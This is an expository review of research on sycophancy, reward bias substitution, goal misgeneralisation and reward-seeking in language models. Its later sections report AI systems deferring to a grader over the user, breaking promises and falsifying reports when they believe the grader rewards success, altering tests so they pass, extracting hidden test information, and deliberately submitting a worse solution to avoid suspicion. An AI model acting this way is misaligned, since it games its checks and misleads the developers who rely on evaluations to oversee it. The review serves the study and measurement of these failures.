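Part of the conflict comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a user's claim shifts a model's log-odds by 2 towards a wrong answer. A model that initially favoured the right answer by 1 switches, while one that favoured it by 4 does not, even though the claim shifted both equally. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured the right answer's initial lead separately from the shift caused by the claim in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. From the smallest to the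 largest model in a family, the median lead grew by 2.9 in base models and 7.7 in instruction-tuned ones. The shift became slightly larger in base models and smaller in tuned ones. Larger tuned models therefore switched less often, while the rate in base models barely changed with size.

Instruction tuning also had opposite effects at different sizes. The tuned version was more robust in 17 of 23 pairs under the kind of pressure that worked best on each model. Five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers who tested only small models could therefore conclude that tuning makes sycophancy worse, while those who tested only large ones could conclude that it helps.

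In October 2026, Yao, Parihar and colleagues argued in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the literature had also been combining two different behaviours. They followed five families of models from pretraining to release. Every base model already moved towards an answer that someone in the prompt claimed was right, and moved further when that person was a professor than when they were a stranger described as unreliable. Later training mostly kept this ranking, but made the models between two and twenty times as firm in their own answers. The models therefore changed their answers less often, but did not necessarily give the claim less weight.

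Giving in to a user during a conversation had a different origin. When the user only expressed doubt, base models usually kept their correct answers, but every later version dropped them more often. Even on the 20% of questions where they had been most certain, the released models gave up between 6% and 52% of their correct answers. When the user suggested another answer, several released models gave up answers they were confident in almost as readily as ones they were unsure of. The PaLM study measured responses to claims in the prompt, while Hong and colleagues measured responses to pushback, so both could be right.

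Preference training did not always cause this second behaviour. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most often after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and DPO then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. Both results are consistent with the amplification rule, because the direction of the change depends on whether the comparisons favour agreement or correction.

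Yao and colleagues also tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger base models were little firmer than smaller ones. De Marez and colleagues did find that firmness grew with size in base models, perhaps because their smallest models were far smaller. Neither study supports a general law that sycophancy grows with capability. Larger tuned models usually defend what they know better than smaller ones do, but the habit of deferring to users persists at every size tested. A low rate of changed answers may only mean that a model is stubborn and would also resist a user who was right.

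### Suppressing one feature can strengthen another

A developer who notices that a reward model favours longer responses can subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "reward bias substitution" for when the penalty shifts the optimisation pressure onto another spurious feature.

The amplification rule shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length and expressed confidence, and that both features are normally distributed with variance 1 under the starting policy. Caveats make an answer longer and less confident, so let the correlation between the features be −0.5. Optimisation moves the average features by $k\Sigma w$, where $w$ contains the weights and $\Sigma$ the covariances. With $k = 1$ and a weight of 0.5 on confidence, the changes are as follows.

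| Weight on length | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −1.25 | 1 |

In the top row, the reward for length lowers confidence because longer answers contain more caveats. When the developer removes that reward, confidence rises, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed. If length and confidence were positively correlated, removing the reward for length would reduce both, so whether one replaces the other depends on how they are related.

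Lamparth and colleagues observed this pattern in a language model. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model, with four runs each for no length penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the strong penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
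| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy didn't change during training, so the penalty caused both the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. The rise in confidence is good evidence of substitution. The drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a penalty on words may also remove useful reasoning, whether or not confidence changes.

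Developers can easily miss this kind of failure, because they usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true reward of every answer is known. Their proof uses several starting policies that share a test set and reward models. Optimisation leads each policy to different answers, so the same correction helps one and harms another.

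On one set of prompts, a published method for removing length bias cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. But those figures pool answers to different prompts, whereas a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, four of the five models ended up penalising length, and in three of them the negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation had been. Bharadwaj and colleagues produced the same kind of overcorrection for lists and flattery.

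Detecting substitution requires optimising a policy against the reward model before and after the correction, then comparing the answers' true quality and other spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to remove such biases, and none reported all of this. They recommend testing with at least two starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Even if a correction passes these tests, the policy may have learned to exploit a feature that nobody measured.

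## Which goals agents learn when several fit the reward

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward can't distinguish them. When the agent later meets a situation where the goals differ, it may competently pursue the one that was only correlated with reward in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and the wrong goal a proxy. The proxy is like the background in Waterbirds, which is correlated with the type of bird in the training images.

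Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate this from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible. To do so they need a test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. Let $\tau$ be a record of everything an agent does in an episode. They compare two explanations of it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

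The left sum covers agents that each pursue some reward function $R$. The right sum covers fixed policies $d$ that have no goal, and $\eta$ is the prior weight of each candidate. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that acts at random. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do it by following an expert. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed that partner too, even though it could observe its reward falling. An agent moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

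### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game that generates its levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only points in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

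The variety in the training levels taught the agents to handle new obstacles but not which goal to pursue, because going right and getting the coin coincided in every level. More levels from the same generator would not have fixed this. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares improved them further.

Even the agents trained without such levels were somewhat sensitive to the coin, missing it less often than they would have if it were invisible. Their behaviour in training could also be explained by heading for a tall wall rather than going right, though further tests favoured going right.

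A similar experiment used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Cheese placed away from the corner may have taught the agent less than the exceptions in CoinRun did, because heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese.

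Sometimes the training reward doesn't determine which goal is wrong. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, one agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, though a developer who wanted the agent to seek lines would call this a failure.

### Choosing levels by regret

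Two per cent isn't enough in every game. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three simple maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy reduces the reward, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

Their first theorem shows why a small share of distinguishing levels may fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of training levels are distinguishing, and training stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at this policy. In deployment, if a share $\beta$ of levels are distinguishing and pursuing the proxy loses more than $C$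 on each, the average loss exceeds $\beta C$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. Training on ten times as many levels with the same mix would leave $\alpha$ at 0.01.

The theorem shows that training can end at the proxy, not that it will. The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study changes what training optimises. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is how far its return $V$ falls short of the best return anyone could get there:

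$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Minimax regret training searches for the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses the levels. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary picks those levels. The second theorem follows because some policy has zero regret in every level, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of levels, including the mix in deployment.

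In practice, the adversary keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. Suppose 1 level in 10,000 is distinguishing and the program samples a million levels, finding about 100 distinguishing ones. If the store holds 1,000 levels and the agent already does well on ordinary ones, all 100 stay in the store and make up 10% of it. Under ordinary training, they would make up 0.01% of the data. Sampling more levels therefore helps when something selects the informative ones, even though the source of levels hasn't changed.

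Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two adversaries, one that could only replay levels it had sampled and a more flexible one, ACCEL, that also made small edits to them. They estimated regret using either the agent's best past score in a level or the level's best possible score, computed exactly.

| Game | Proxy | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | Needs about 10% distinguishing levels | Every version works at 1%, some at lower shares |
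| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | Works from about 1% | Works at some lower shares |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | Needs about 10% | ACCEL works at every positive share with exact regret, but does worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

The failure in the last row comes from the regret estimate. Agents earn reward only for opening chests, and each chest needs a key. They trained mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, where collecting every key is sensible, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. With so few chests, an agent seldom gets a high score by luck. If the best possible score in a level is 0.9 but the agent has never scored above 0.5, its estimated regret is zero when it scores 0.5 again, and the adversary drops the level even though the agent could still learn a lot from it.

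An adversary also can't replay a distinguishing level it never encounters. ACCEL worked even when the original mix had no distinguishing levels, as long as its edits could turn ordinary levels into them. But someone has to build a generator that can produce such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding or making them.

Shah and colleagues had asked for studies of how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale. Results from these games partly answer this for the number of training steps. In the game with the dish, substantially longer training made the ordinary method only slightly more robust.

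### A proxy that every environment shares

The minimax guarantee assumes that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels. Suppose the proxy is to get the approval of the grader, the process that scores the agent's work. Approval is the reward in every level, so an agent that pursues it perfectly has no regret anywhere. No level is then distinguishing under Abdel Sadek and colleagues' definition, so an adversary cannot find one.

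More varied training removes the goal "go right" because a new game can put the coin elsewhere. But every training environment has a grader, so varying the tasks doesn't separate reward from the grader's approval. Tie training has the same limitation when a grader decides which answers are equally good.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may want approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. In either case, it behaves as intended while the grader rewards what the developers want, but it can fail when the grader makes mistakes or is absent. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that similar motivations are about as plausible and carry different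 risks, so a search for models that care only about reward could miss models with those motivations.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues give an example in which a user asked a model from OpenAI's o3 training run for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should disregard the request, and answered 4. The researchers chose this example because it is striking, and a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down, so they built a test that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning.

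1. They describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style.
2. A language model expands each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos. The documents describe what the authorities prefer but not how AI models behave, so that a model can't simply copy the behaviour.
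3. They fine-tune one copy of the model under test on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the style.

If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other authority and $f$ the style, the measure is

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that always follows the grader scores +100 percentage points, one that always follows the other authority scores −100, and one that ignores both scores 0. This score is the direct measure of spurious reliance from the start of the report, applied to a belief instead of a picture's background.

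The tests need authorities whose preferences conflict, because in early tests that gave only one authority's preference, models assumed that the others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership. It identified the right authority each time on short Python tasks. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, also reports tests on two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. In the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in the model based on Kimi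 K2.5, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned cheating more weakly.

They then tested checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in the o3 run, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour trended upward during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively flat.

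Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Preferences swapped | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result. The late checkpoint would therefore have looked far more honest in an evaluation it interpreted as grading honesty than in one it interpreted as grading success.

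Some of the change could have a cause other than motivation. A later checkpoint might absorb the documents better or apply them more readily while coding. The flat gaps between other authorities are evidence against a general rise in deference, but they don't rule out these explanations, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. Both sets of documents also reduced the early checkpoint's promise-breaking well below its usual rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient. They limit their claims to the tasks they tested and can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the two sets of documents.

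The result may not hold for other models. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and didn't find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 and o3 differ in more than their training, so the two results don't show why the effect appeared in only one of them. The studies compare stages of training, so they don't isolate the effect of model size.

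### Does variety favour reward-seeking?

Varied training might do worse than leave reward-seeking in place. Suppose a model can earn the reward in each of $N$ environments either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader checks. Otherwise it fails. A standard reinforcement learning update strengthens each approach in proportion to how often the model uses it. If it uses the habit with probability $q$ and reasons about the grader with probability $p$, one update in every environment strengthens them in the ratio

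$$\frac{\text{boost to grader reasoning}}{\text{boost to each habit}} = \frac{Np}{q}$$

because the updates to grader reasoning add up across environments. Say the model starts out using the habit 100 times as often. With 10 environments, each habit gets ten times the boost that grader reasoning gets. With 1,000 environments, grader reasoning gets ten times the boost of any habit.

*Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this kind and finds that reward-seeking can dominate even from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. On a log-log plot of starting probability against training diversity, the boundary of the region where reward-seeking dominates is roughly a straight line. The ratio above also gives a straight line on such a plot, where $p/q = 1/N$.

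Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives researchers a way to test such arguments quantitatively. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This prediction assumes that total compute is fixed, so adding environments also means less training on each one and less reinforcement of the habits specific to it. Applying the framework to reward-seeking requires a way to detect that trait, which is difficult when a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act alike.

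The calculation above also assumes that learning to consult the grader in one environment carries over to the others. If each grader needs its own tricks, much of the advantage disappears. Trying to do what the user wants is also useful in every environment, so the calculation doesn't favor reward-seeking alone. Variety should strengthen both goals and weaken narrow habits.

### When growing skill breaks the correlation

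In CoinRun, the researchers broke the correlation by moving the coin. An agent can also break a correlation itself if it becomes good enough to reach situations it never met in training.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. A shield destroys a monster on contact but earns no reward. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was useful. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed this, because training then included time after the monsters were gone.

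In another of their games, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. It learned continuously, without resets. At first it chopped so slowly that chopping faster always earned more. Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the game, and reward stayed near zero for a long time before the agent learned to chop less. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, it cut down every tree and could not recover.

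For an AI that writes programs, the correlation may be between passing the tests and working properly. Suppose an early model writes a working program for 40% of tasks and fails the tests on the rest, so every program that passes works. A later model writes working programs for 70% of tasks, and in half of the remaining cases it alters the tests so that they pass. Its pass rate is 85%, and about 18% of its passes are fake. The later model writes more working programs, but a pass is now weaker evidence that a program works. No amount of data from the early model would have included a fake pass, because that model couldn't produce one.

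In two reported cases, real models did something similar that a weaker model could not have done. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. They also cite Anthropic's report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution on the grounds that a perfect score would look suspicious.

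If training continues as the model improves, its new behaviour produces new examples, and what it learns from them depends on how the grader scores them. In the tree game, the agent's reward fell when the trees ran out, so it could correct its behaviour where trees still grew back. A grader that accepts altered tests would instead reinforce altering them.

### Do pretrained models already have the right goal?

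CoinRun agents had to learn what to pursue from pixels and a score, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about what people want before reinforcement learning begins. On this view, reinforcement learning only has to select a goal that the model already represents. Similarly, refitting the last layer of a Waterbirds network can make it rely more on bird features that it had learned but hardly used. Selecting a goal this way could take very little data. If a model started with 1,000 equally likely goals and each well-chosen example ruled out half of those left, ten examples would be enough to single out one.

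*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) provides some support. OpenAI had found that using reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios also improved models on a range of other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, with 100 training steps of 32 prompts each, or at most 3,200 different prompts. The model improved in subject areas missing from the training and became more robust to prompts that pushed it towards a harmful persona. Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien attribute this mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

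Broad gains like these would appear if a little training had selected a goal the model already represented, but also if the model had learned that graders reward honesty, since graders score the tests too. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Knowing the intended goal doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a pretrained language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples. In each example, the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then computed an expression. The prompt also told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" It asked at least one question, as in every example, instead of following the instruction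 that stated the goal. Gopher is far weaker than current models, so this is only weak evidence about them.

A harder problem for the argument is that a capable model also represents its grader. Højmark and colleagues expect a model's concepts of user, developer and grader to become sharper as it improves. A few examples could then train it to aim at satisfying any of the three, and only the examples that the grader misjudges distinguish doing what the user intends from getting the grader's approval. If the grader misjudges 1% of tasks, a model that always does what the user wants earns 99% of the available reward and a perfect reward-seeker earns all of it. Removing those mistakes would remove the incentive to switch to reward-seeking, but both goals would then earn the same reward, so the result would depend on which one the model already favored.

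Developers can try to shift that starting point with demonstrations or safety training. The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so their results don't show whether safety training would make a model care about honesty or only teach it to recognize when graders reward honesty.
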